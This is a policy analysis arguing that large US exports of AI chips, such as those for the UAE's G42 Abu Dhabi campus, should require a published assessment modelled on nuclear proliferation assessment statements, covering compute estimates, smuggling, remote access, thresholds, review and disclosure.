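The design below combines these proposals with the tasks of an NPAS, a combination nobody has proposed. For each question, the table shows the NPAS counterpart, if any, and the closest published proposal.

| Question | Counterpart in an NPAS | Closest published proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Does the deal contain certain minimum terms? | The check against the nine criteria | Security measures listed by Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy |
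| Who would own, run and rent the computing power? | State's customary overview of the partner's nuclear programme | End-user details in the U.S. Senate bill |
| What could they do with it? | None required | Effect on the American lead, in the U.S. Senate bill |
| Could someone divert the chips? | Adequacy of safeguards | "Verifiable and enforceable mechanisms" in the U.S. Senate bill |
| Could a rival use the chips remotely or steal model weights? | None for remote use; limits on sensitive technology for weights | Security measures listed by Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy |
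| How good are the partner's export controls, and how close is it to rivals? | The intelligence addendum and State's customary coverage | Concessions listed by Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy |
| What could the United States do if the partner broke the terms? | The right to demand goods back | Leverage over future supply, in Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy |
| What would the partner do without the deal? | None required | Supply from other sources, in the U.S. House of Representatives draft |

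The legal check is the hardest part to copy, because no law sets minimum terms for a chip deal the way the nine criteria do for a 123 agreement.

The Carnegie list could serve as a first draft of such criteria. Companies receiving large quantities of chips would cut their financial ties to China and Russia and remove Chinese and Russian technology. They would follow the National Security Agency's guidance on securing AI systems, ask the US government before passing chips on, and regularly report where the chips were. Until Congress adopted a list like this, officials could only publish the terms of each deal and explain why they thought the terms were adequate.

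### How much computing power the Abu Dhabi campus could hold

Officials usually describe these deals by the number of chips, while data-centre developers use megawatts. An assessment would have to convert both figures into computing power, since neither measures how much a buyer would get.

Just Security gives a rate of 35,000 chips per 100 megawatts, which implies about 1.75 million chips for the full 5-gigawatt campus. A higher rate in Soliman's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2026) implies 2.5 million. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy equate one Nvidia GB200 with about 2.5 H100s. If the newer GB300 is similar, the campus would hold between 4.4 million and 6.25 million H100-equivalents.

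Data from other sites widen the range:

- Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, puts Amazon's New Carlisle site at about 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 gigawatts. That implies 3.2 million for 5 gigawatts.
- The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives a world total of 15 million, drawing over 10 gigawatts. That implies about 7.5 million.
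- Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) projects 4.2 million at a 2-gigawatt site in Texas by late 2028, which implies 10.5 million.

Newer chips do more work per watt, which probably explains most of the difference between the estimates. The later parts of the Abu Dhabi campus will open years from now with newer chips, so the higher estimates may prove more accurate.

Even the number of chips in the November 2025 approvals is ambiguous. Nvidia uses the name GB300 for a module containing two Blackwell processors, but the Carnegie ratio fits a single processor. G42 received permission for about 87,500 H100-equivalents if Commerce was counting processors, or about 175,000 if it was counting modules. A published assessment could settle this with one line stating which unit Commerce counted.

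### What that computing power could train

Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40 per cent of that. The time needed to repeat the run is its size divided by the combined speed of the chips. The table uses Just Security's figure for power and counts each chip as 2.5 H100s.

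| Part of the deal | Chips | H100-equivalents | Days to repeat the Grok 4 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 approval for G42 | 35,000 | 87,500 | 165 |
| First 200 megawatts of the campus | 70,000 | 175,000 | 83 |
| G42's planned share for one year, a fifth of 500,000 | 100,000 | 250,000 | 58 |
| First gigawatt of the campus | 350,000 | 875,000 | 17 |
| Whole campus | 1.75 million | 4.4 million | 3 |

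These times are rough. They assume that every chip works on a single job, which becomes harder as the number of chips grows. On the other hand, developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025) estimates that the computing power needed halves every eight months. If that rate has held since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, G42 could train an equally capable model in less than six weeks with the chips Commerce approved that November.

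Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy judged in May 2025 that exporting tens of thousands of chips over two or three years would be a manageable risk. They thought more than about 400,000 H100-equivalents within two years would put Gulf companies on track to build frontier-scale data centres, and a single company with more than a million by 2027 could perhaps build the world's largest training cluster. G42's planned share would reach 500,000 in two years, which is above the level for frontier-scale data centres but well below the level for the largest cluster.

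The Carnegie estimates are already dated. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The 400,000 level would have to rise to about 2.5 million by December 2026 to keep its position relative to the frontier. By that standard, G42's planned share looks much less threatening to the American lead, but the whole campus would still be very large. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

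A buyer can fall behind the frontier and still become more dangerous, since the same chips can train better models every year. Tens of thousands of chips are enough for some military work. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy point out that El Capitan, a US government supercomputer, runs nuclear simulations on 44,000 AMD chips. An assessment would therefore need to cover both what the buyer could do with the chips and how it would compare with leading American developers.

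The assessment would also have to follow changes in the plan. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that construction of the first phase will continue, with 200 megawatts due in 2026, but that the UAE will probably spread the rest across several sites. Spreading it out would make one huge training run harder, but would matter much less to companies that rent out chips or serve finished models.

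Officials are also considering building some facilities underground or inside mountains, which could make the campus harder for outsiders to measure. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes estimating a site's capacity from satellite images, partly by counting its cooling units and fans. Because BIS set no quantity limit in its July 2026 rule, G42's actual share could exceed any figure reported so far.

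### Who would own, run and rent the chips

The largest users may not own any chips. One company may own a data centre, another may run it and many others may rent time on it. An assessment would have to identify the owner, the operator and the renters, or at least show how much computing power each group would control.

American companies would get four-fifths of the chips under the reported split. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy prefer American subsidiaries or joint ventures to a deal dominated by one Gulf company, because Washington could hold an American firm responsible. But they acknowledge that American companies have limited knowledge of what their customers do, so an assessment would have to look beyond ownership.

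The customers in Abu Dhabi could include much of the Emirati state. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the first gigawatt will be enough to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the most advanced AI models, according to The Straits Times. Since BIS has already cleared the Emirati armed forces to receive chips, the assessment would need to specify which military uses the United States intended to support.

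Companies will not want to publish their customer lists, so the public text could give shares for broad groups, such as American AI developers, the Emirati government and foreign businesses, and the classified annex could name the customers. Outsiders already make similar estimates. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* explains how Epoch AI estimates the computing power used by five leading American developers from their power disclosures, financial filings and other evidence. The government could do the same for G42 with much better information.

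### Smuggling and locating chips

Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) says that news organisations have documented American chips reaching China despite the controls. The multi-billion-dollar scheme that Kessler described to Congress suggests that smugglers can operate on a large scale. But court cases and news reports cover only discovered smuggling, so they do not measure the total or the share of chips sent to a particular country that goes missing.

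An assessment would need to give at least a range for the partner's likely rate of chip loss, because even a small rate could matter. One per cent of a 1.75-million-chip campus would be 17,500 chips, almost as many as the 18,000 in the first phase of Humain's deal. A visit confirming that the campus was full of working computers would not detect a loss of that size. Inspectors would need serial numbers, repair records and a way to check chips that had supposedly broken.

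Location checks could help. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to provide location verification within 180 days, and the government would then study further security measures. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* lists possible methods, including export certificates, software-based authentication and regular check-ins with a server.

In a check-in, a trusted server can estimate how far away a chip is by timing its reply to a challenge that the chip can answer only with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the challenge being sent must have come from a chip less than 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can make a chip appear farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it appear closer without copying the key or interfering with the hardware. Timing from a server in Abu Dhabi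 would be precise enough to show that a chip had not gone to China, but not to show which building it was in.

It is less clear how well such methods would work across millions of chips whose owners might want to defeat them. A U.S. House amendment would have required Commerce to assess which mechanisms could reliably verify whether someone had diverted a chip, which suggests that officials have not yet settled the question. Another House draft would require exporters to report credible information that someone had moved chips, transferred them to another user or tampered with them, including by faking their location. An assessment of the UAE would have to show which of these checks applied there and how often they had failed.

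### Remote access and stolen models

Nuclear safeguards are a poor guide to monitoring remote access to chips. Uranium has to move before a distant country can use it, and inspectors can measure what is left. A Chinese company could rent chips in Abu Dhabi without moving them from where the owner reported them, so checking their location would not reveal the rental.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls cloud access "a path of least resistance" for restricted buyers trying to get around controls on physical exports. If the July rule ended the licence limits on this access in the UAE, as Just Security warned, officials would have to explain which duties G42 still had, who checked its customers and whether the United States could inspect its records.

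They would also have to decide how much Chinese use to allow. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy would stop Chinese customers from training advanced models or doing military and intelligence work on exported chips, but would not ban them from every foreign cloud service. They argue that China's dependence on such services benefits the United States. However, a complete ban would be easier to check, because an operator may struggle to distinguish advanced training from other work. An assessment could state which policy the government had chosen and how the government would enforce it.

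Someone could also steal the weights of an American model running in the Gulf. The weights are not part of the chip shipment, so officials could write a sound assessment of the hardware and still overlook them. Alper and Nellis reported for Reuters in March 2026 that a draft chip export rule did not address exports of model weights. An assessment of the campus would need to describe the security of both the models and the buildings, although the details would belong in the classified annex.

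### The partner's record and the remedies

An assessment would compare the partner's promises with its conduct. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in exchange for American technology, according to The Straits Times. Officials could check whether Emirati state funds still invest in Chinese AI or chipmaking, whether G42's data centres contain Huawei equipment and whether the UAE has kept its promises under earlier licences. They could also cite the numbers of inspections, seizures and prosecutions to support BIS's description of the country as a "regional leader" in trade controls.

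If the UAE broke its promises, the United States could stop supplying new chips. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy consider this the strongest U.S. tool, because AI chips need replacing every three to five years. That short lifespan also makes the assessment easier than an NPAS, which must cover an agreement that usually lasts 30 years. But stopping new supplies would do little about the chips already in place. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* says Gulf states could try to seize control of the chips, and it describes the penalties in the 2025 deals as unclear.

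Section 123 requires agreements to give the United States the right to demand nuclear goods back in certain circumstances. Chip deals could include a similar right, or a way to disable chips remotely, but the assessment would have to consider whether either would work against a government that refused to cooperate. It would also need to explain what the partner could buy elsewhere. If Chinese companies could not supply comparable chips in similar quantities, the United States could probably demand stricter terms without losing the sale.

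### What would trigger an assessment

The AI OVERWATCH Act would require BIS to act before approving a licence. A similar duty for the Gulf would not have applied to the July 2026 rule in the Federal Register, because BIS used that rule to move the UAE to a new country group and let G42 buy chips without a licence. G42 could have bought a million more chips without triggering an assessment. The State Department writes an NPAS for the agreement rather than for each shipment, so it has to do so before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses the first reactor export.

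A chip assessment could instead accompany any government decision that let buyers in one country acquire more than a set amount of computing power, including any permission with no quantity limit. Such decisions would include a single licence, several licences added together, a change of country group, an addition to a list of approved buyers and a decision to stop enforcing a rule. They would also include agreements between governments, such as the framework that the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls the "US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership".

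Most published thresholds are set in numbers of chips. Alper and Nellis describe a draft rule under which foreign companies wanting up to 100,000 chips would need assurances from their governments, while installations of up to 200,000 could also require visits by American officials. For 200,000 or more, Washington was considering requiring investment in American data centres or security guarantees. The administration withdrew the draft before formally issuing it, according to Fudan University. A simple chip count does not account for differences in performance, so a buyer could get two and a half times as much computing power from the same number of chips by choosing Blackwells over H100s.

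A threshold in megawatts would be easier to apply early, because officials usually know a site's planned power supply long before the chips arrive. It would also go out of date more slowly. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record for electrical power at one site doubles every ten months, while the record for computing power doubles every seven. But 5 gigawatts could supply anywhere from about 3 million to more than 10 million H100-equivalents, and a threshold for individual sites would miss a campus that its owner had divided into smaller sites.

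H100-equivalents are the best of the three units because they come closest to measuring what the buyer receives. BIS already uses each chip's processing performance to decide whether to control it. A reasonable starting threshold would be 100,000 H100-equivalents for one country over two years. That is above the "tens of thousands" the Carnegie researchers considered manageable and well below the 400,000 that worried them.

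The November 2025 approval for G42 would have fallen just below the threshold, at 87,500, unless Commerce was counting two-processor modules. To deal with such cases, Congress could let State, Defense, Energy or the Director of National Intelligence require an assessment of a deal below the threshold. This would copy the rule for nuclear subsequent arrangements, under which any of several agencies can make State write an NPAS. BIS could raise the threshold each year as chips improved, but would have to publish its reasons.

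A threshold based only on quantity would also cover allies such as Japan and the United Kingdom. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, criticised the March draft for applying its licence requirements globally. But an assessment need not delay every shipment, and the assessment for a close ally could be short, especially if it relied on an earlier one for the same country.

### Who would write and review it

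Commerce has the best data on chip exports, but it also negotiated the Gulf approvals and pressed the UAE to invest in the United States. State could write the assessment instead, with Commerce supplying the terms and Energy, whose laboratories run supercomputers like El Capitan, calculating what the chips could do. State also wants good relations with the partner, so it would not be completely neutral. It would need to source every factual claim and work directly with intelligence analysts, which it did not do for the 2008 Russia assessment.

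Krishnamoorthi's draft bill already names suitable reviewers: State, Defense, Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. The law would also have to specify which documents each must read, so that no office skipped an annex, as GAO found Energy's intelligence office had in 2010.

Reviewers would get at least 20 working days, starting only when they received a complete draft. This is close to the time in State's own procedures, but without the exception for the National Security Council. It would spare Defense another rushed review of unfinished drafts. The President could shorten the review in an emergency after explaining the reason to Congress. After the review, each reviewer would confirm that it had read the final text, to avoid repeating the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's mistake of voting on an outdated annex.

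State never adopted GAO's recommendation for handling conflicting views. In a chip assessment, every reviewing agency would state in a signed document whether it agreed, and the public version would name any that did not. An agency could put its reasons in the classified annex if they depended on secret intelligence. The AI OVERWATCH Act's provision for an alternative assessment by the Director of National Intelligence is a partial model, but it would not let Defense or Energy record an objection.

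The Director would write the classified annex instead of commenting on another department's draft. The intelligence agencies could then decide what it should cover, which they had no time to consider in 2008. An annual assessment of China's chipmaking, which the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) proposed, could give them a common starting point. BIS would use that assessment to set performance limits on chip sales and keep China's total computing power to 10 per cent of America's. The Director could also use it when judging how much a Chinese company would gain by renting chips in the Gulf.

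State would update the assessment every year, and sooner if the partner changed its plans or someone diverted chips. In 2010, the intelligence agencies relied on two-year-old analysis for Russia. Analysis that old would be even less useful for chips, because computing power grows so quickly. For Abu Dhabi, the obvious time for an update would be before 6 April 2027, when G42's exemption expires and BIS must decide whether to renew it.

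## Should large chip exports require a published assessment?

The argument for requiring a published assessment assumes that large chip exports change what a country can do strategically, that a written public analysis improves the decision or at least makes officials answer for it, that the government can publish enough of the analysis to be useful, and that the benefit is worth the delay. People dispute all four claims, although most of the public debate has been about sales to China rather than to partners such as the UAE.

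### Are AI chips strategic enough?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in December 2026 that national security should set some boundaries on chip sales. Within those boundaries, he wrote, "America is stronger when U.S. companies compete — and win", according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). He argues that a ban would leave the Chinese market to Huawei and push it to develop better chips. On this view, AI chips are commercial goods that rival suppliers also sell. They also age, so a mistaken sale matters for three to five years, while a reactor can run for decades.

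Chinese researchers do not seem to think American chips are easy to replace. In January 2026 Alibaba's top AI scientist gave at most a 20 per cent chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years, mainly because China lacked computing power. Khawam, who reports the forecast, adds that Huawei's chips remain well behind Nvidia's in performance and production volume. The UAE could reportedly buy half a million top-end chips a year, equivalent to about 1.25 million H100s. That is nearly three times what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026, so no Chinese supplier could have filled the order.

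The ageing of chips is a better objection, but AI can change a lot in three years. The Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency and large technology companies urged organisations to upgrade their encryption because advances in AI had put current systems at risk. A country that used its chips to read another country's secrets would still have those secrets after the chips wore out.

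This evidence shows that a large stock of chips matters, but it doesn't show that every large export is dangerous, and most of it concerns China. A data centre in Abu Dhabi that Microsoft runs for local hospitals might carry little risk, while one that rents chips to a Chinese military supplier might carry a lot. That is a reason to examine large deals before deciding how to treat them, and not to examine small ones.

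### Does writing an assessment change anything?

Congress appears never to have blocked a 123 agreement. Kerr and Nikitin's history of the agreements includes no resolution of disapproval that became law. Congress did delay exports under China's first agreement until 1998, by attaching conditions in 1985 and suspending cooperation after the Tiananmen Square crackdown. President Bush withdrew the Russian agreement himself in 2008. If an NPAS is meant to stop bad agreements, there is little evidence that it has done so in almost fifty years.

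The NPAS has done better at making awkward facts public. Senator Corker could quote State's criticisms of China at a public hearing in 2015, and critics of the Saudi agreement could cite State's admission that the country lacked comprehensive export controls. Neither had to rely on a leak. But State had negotiated both agreements, and it concluded both times that the controls were adequate. Critics can use the facts in an NPAS even if they don't trust its conclusion.

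Chip exports have no such record, and a recent disclosure shows what difference one might make. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records for Nvidia and AMD chips. Exporters had asked to sell China 3.4 million chips, and BIS had approved more than 879,000 in six months, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approved total is close to what Khawam had expected the January rule's 50 per cent cap to allow.

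The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. The Defense Department lists all four as Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said this raised doubts about whether Commerce had done "any serious national security review". Commerce replied that its January rule imposed significant extra security requirements, but did not explain why it thought Tencent had met them.

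McGuire also said the chips had been "shipped" to these companies, but the figures were for approvals. Kessler had told Congress in July that "very few" had shipped, and Reuters later reported that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. A written assessment could have separated approvals from deliveries and given the reasons for each approval. The public learned the numbers from Mast's records, without the reasons, up to eleven months after the decisions.

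Senators still wanted the reasons in December, when Huang testified. Elizabeth Warren said a main question was "why our government let him" profit at the expense of national security, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Only Commerce, not Huang, could explain the department's decisions.

An assessment might not have changed those decisions. An administration that wanted to approve 879,000 chips could probably have found officials to write that the conditions were good enough. The argument that an assessment would improve accountability is stronger, especially because export control law exempts these decisions from the usual rules on judicial review. Outsiders who think BIS has made a mistake can rarely ask a court to make it explain its decision.

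### What could the government publish?

The Commerce Department normally has to keep export licensing information confidential. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 applies this rule to licence applications, licences, decisions on them and evidence from investigations (50 U.S.C. § 4820(h), *Enforcement*). The Secretary of Commerce may release the information only after determining that release is in the national interest.

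Commerce defended similar secrecy under an earlier law when a man named Lessner asked for information about export licences. According to a court opinion on Justia, the department's general counsel told him that companies had supplied the information under assurances of confidentiality, and that naming licence holders could reveal competitively significant information. This concern is reasonable, because a rival could learn a lot from knowing how many chips a cloud company had ordered and when they would arrive.

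A government can publish facts about a country without revealing a company's orders. The law on arms exports already makes this distinction. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Disclosure of information* keeps most licence information secret, but makes the countries, types of weapons and quantities public unless officials find that disclosure would harm the national interest. For chips, the equivalent would be the total computing power approved for the UAE, the security conditions and the government's view of whether they were adequate.

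The distinction is less helpful where one company buys most of the chips. A total for Saudi Arabia, for example, might reveal roughly what Humain had ordered. The harm would probably be small, because Humain has announced its own plans and Commerce published the size of the November 2025 approvals for Humain and G42. Commerce can name buyers and quantities in an assessment, as it did when it announced those approvals.

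Terms agreed with another government are harder to publish. Section 4820(h) also protects information that officials obtain or furnish "in connection with any international agreement", which might cover the 2025 framework with the UAE. A law requiring assessments would therefore have to specify which terms the State Department must publish, or the most useful ones could stay secret.

Publicly criticising a partner also strains relations, but the nuclear cases suggest that the strain is manageable. China's agreement took effect after the State Department criticised its reactor sales to Pakistan, and Saudi Arabia did not abandon its agreement when the department described the gaps in its export controls. The greater danger may be that officials soften the public text to avoid a quarrel.

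Intelligence would have to go in the classified annex, which could leave the public without the answer it most wants, as with the Chinese submarine pumps in 2015. If intelligence agencies suspected that one of G42's customers was working for the Chinese military, they would be unlikely to name it publicly. A public assessment would therefore be more informative about quantities, conditions and inspections than about individual customers.

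#### What Congress already receives

The chairman or the senior minority member of a relevant committee can already request licence information, and Commerce must provide it. Gregory Meeks, who wrote to Lutnick about the UAE in August 2026, can use this power as the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The power covers information that Commerce has obtained, which may not include another department's objections. It has also been less useful since July, because G42 no longer has to submit applications that he could request.

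Members cannot publish confidential information unless the full committee determines that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. Mast's announcement cites his own authority under the Act and does not mention a committee vote. Even if his release was proper, the public cannot depend on a chairman to do the same for the next deal.

Congress made some reporting automatic in August 2025. The *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025) requires Commerce to send two congressional committees an annual report listing the applicant, item, end user, estimated value and decision for each application. The report must also give the date, place and result of any end-use check, in which officials verify how a buyer is using the goods. The first report was due by 19 August 2026.

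The law firm Akin Gump points out in *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* that the committees could already have requested all of this. The law also covers only companies that are in arms-embargoed countries and appear on one of two BIS lists, the Entity List or the Military End-User List. Neither G42 nor Humain is in an arms-embargoed country. A Chinese company that appears only on the Defense Department's separate list is not covered either. Only aggregate statistics are exempt from the secrecy rule, and the law does not require Commerce to explain its decisions.

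### Would the delay cost too much?

Slow approvals could drive customers away. Khawam writes that exporters can face complex licensing even when selling to close allies, and that this could push partners towards Chinese alternatives. CSIS made a similar argument about the caps in the AI Diffusion Rule. The risk is plausible, but Khawam gives no example of a buyer that switched, and for now Chinese suppliers would struggle to fill a very large order. A buyer who needs a few thousand chips has more choice, which is another reason to exempt small sales.

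Little public evidence shows how long BIS takes to license a large chip deal, or how much of that time it spends on analysis. The first approvals for G42 and Humain came six months after Trump announced the Gulf deals, and Commerce reportedly spent part of that time pressing the UAE about its investments. BIS had cleared about ten Chinese buyers for the H200 by May 2026, four months after its new rule, but Reuters found that none had received any chips. Beijing's hesitation was partly responsible. In both cases, officials could have written an assessment while other matters held up the exports.

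If a shipment has to wait for a review of four weeks, about the length suggested earlier, the delay takes up roughly 1.5 to 2.6 per cent of a chip's working life of three to five years. A 90-day congressional review like the one for nuclear agreements would take up 5 to 8 per cent. Much of the potential delay therefore comes from giving Congress time to object, and a law could require the assessment without requiring the wait. Officials could also start the assessment when a developer plans a data centre, since even a fast project in the UAE takes nearly two years to connect.

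Congress can also shorten a review when nobody objects. In December 2016 it passed a law approving the renewed nuclear agreement with Norway, because too few days remained in the session to complete the normal review. It could do the same for a chip deal with a close ally.

The demand on staff time is a more serious problem, because Kessler already considers BIS's enforcement staff overstretched. An official who spent a month writing about the UAE would have a month less to look for smuggled chips. Having State write the assessment would help, but Commerce would still have to supply much of the evidence.

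However, one assessment might replace many smaller reviews, such as the reviews of about 50 licence applications a year that BIS expected its UAE rule to remove. If officials had first examined the country thoroughly and published a good case for relaxing the requirement, they could have spent less time on each later shipment. The work of writing an assessment would be much harder to justify if they still had to review every licence as before.

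### How far the nuclear comparison holds

When the State Department assesses an agreement with a country that has no nuclear weapons, it can draw on the work of IAEA inspectors, who work for neither government. No international agency inspects AI data centres, so to assess a chip export, American officials would have to rely on exporters, operators, their own visits and intelligence.

The Atomic Energy Act also requires the United States to stop nuclear exports to a country without nuclear weapons that materially violates its IAEA safeguards agreement, unless the President waives the requirement, as Kerr and Nikitin explain. For some decisions on reprocessing, the Secretaries of State and Energy must give "foremost consideration" to whether the United States would learn of a diversion well before the country could make a bomb. That test seems very hard to meet for rented chips, because a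 customer can switch from permitted to forbidden work in minutes and the chips look the same afterwards.

Chips are in one respect easier to control than nuclear material, because a data centre cannot make new chips the way a reactor makes new plutonium. A few American companies design nearly all the chips that matter, and their sales records should give officials a fairly complete count to start from. The count becomes less reliable when customers resell the chips. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Huang told senators that he could not answer for his customers' own sales.

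Without inspectors, an assessment is more necessary because nobody else is checking the partner's promises. It is also less credible, since State could call the controls adequate with very little independent evidence, and a reassuring document might then do more harm than no document. State would have to distinguish what American officials had verified from what G42 or the Emirati government had told them, and admit when it did not know.

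Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statements have been written with weak inspection evidence before, since Russia and China choose which of their nuclear plants to offer for inspection. But the reviews of the nuclear cooperation agreements with those countries relied heavily on intelligence, and the Government Accountability Office found serious problems with how the State Department had used intelligence in the Russia review. A chip assessment would depend even more on careful sourcing.

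### Conditions, briefings and audits

Publishing the security conditions would be the easiest alternative. Soliman has asked Commerce to do this for the Gulf deals. BIS published detailed conditions for H200 sales to China, which let outside analysts point out the ones that would be hard to verify. Publishing the Gulf conditions would allow the same scrutiny, but it would not show whether G42 was following them or what risks the government thought remained.

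Regular briefings would let officials discuss intelligence and sensitive negotiations, but they would leave the public out. A section of the U.S. Code already requires the President to notify two congressional committees before amending the export regulations and to explain the "intent and rationale". That requirement would have applied to the July rule for the UAE. Khawam sees a model in the confidential consultations on arms sales, but thinks writing that process into law would probably be counterproductive, because it works only while both sides want it to. Briefings can stop when one side is unwilling. During the Saudi nuclear talks, the foreign affairs committees apparently went more than a year without one.

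Audits after export would provide evidence that is unavailable when an advance assessment is written. The U.S. Code already allows the Commerce Department to carry out "post-shipment verifications", and it does not let the department withhold licence information from the Government Accountability Office. Auditors could compare serial numbers with sales records, visit data centres and check who had rented the chips.

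The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, shows why this matters. In November 2023, three weeks after Commerce tightened its rules on Chinese-owned buyers, a newly formed Singapore company became Megaspeed's owner. Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider four days later. Megaspeed had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, but it went on to buy billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Its suppliers did not need a licence because Megaspeed was a Singapore company on paper. McGuire, who gives this account for the Council on Foreign Relations, says Megaspeed diverted chips to China. Huang told Congress that it had not, according to *Jensen Huang tells Congress 'national security must set the boundaries'* (Stanciuc, 2026). The public still doesn't know how many chips went to each destination.

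A requirement to assess large licences would not have caught Megaspeed, because there was no licence. BIS responded in November 2026 by requiring licences for AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. It also barred Chinese companies from renting large quantities of chips that they could not buy. Auditors could check whether data centres are obeying the new rules, but they would arrive after the chips, and by then a prohibited customer might already have trained a model.

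Conditions and audits together would probably be enough for a single licensed sale to a known buyer, because BIS can still refuse the next application. The case for a full assessment is strongest when the government gives up that control, as it did when it let G42 import chips without a licence or a limit on quantity. In such cases, a written explanation that Congress and the public can check seems worth a few weeks of delay. The explanation would be more believable if GAO audited the chips already delivered to G42 and Humain. Congress could request that audit now without passing a new law.
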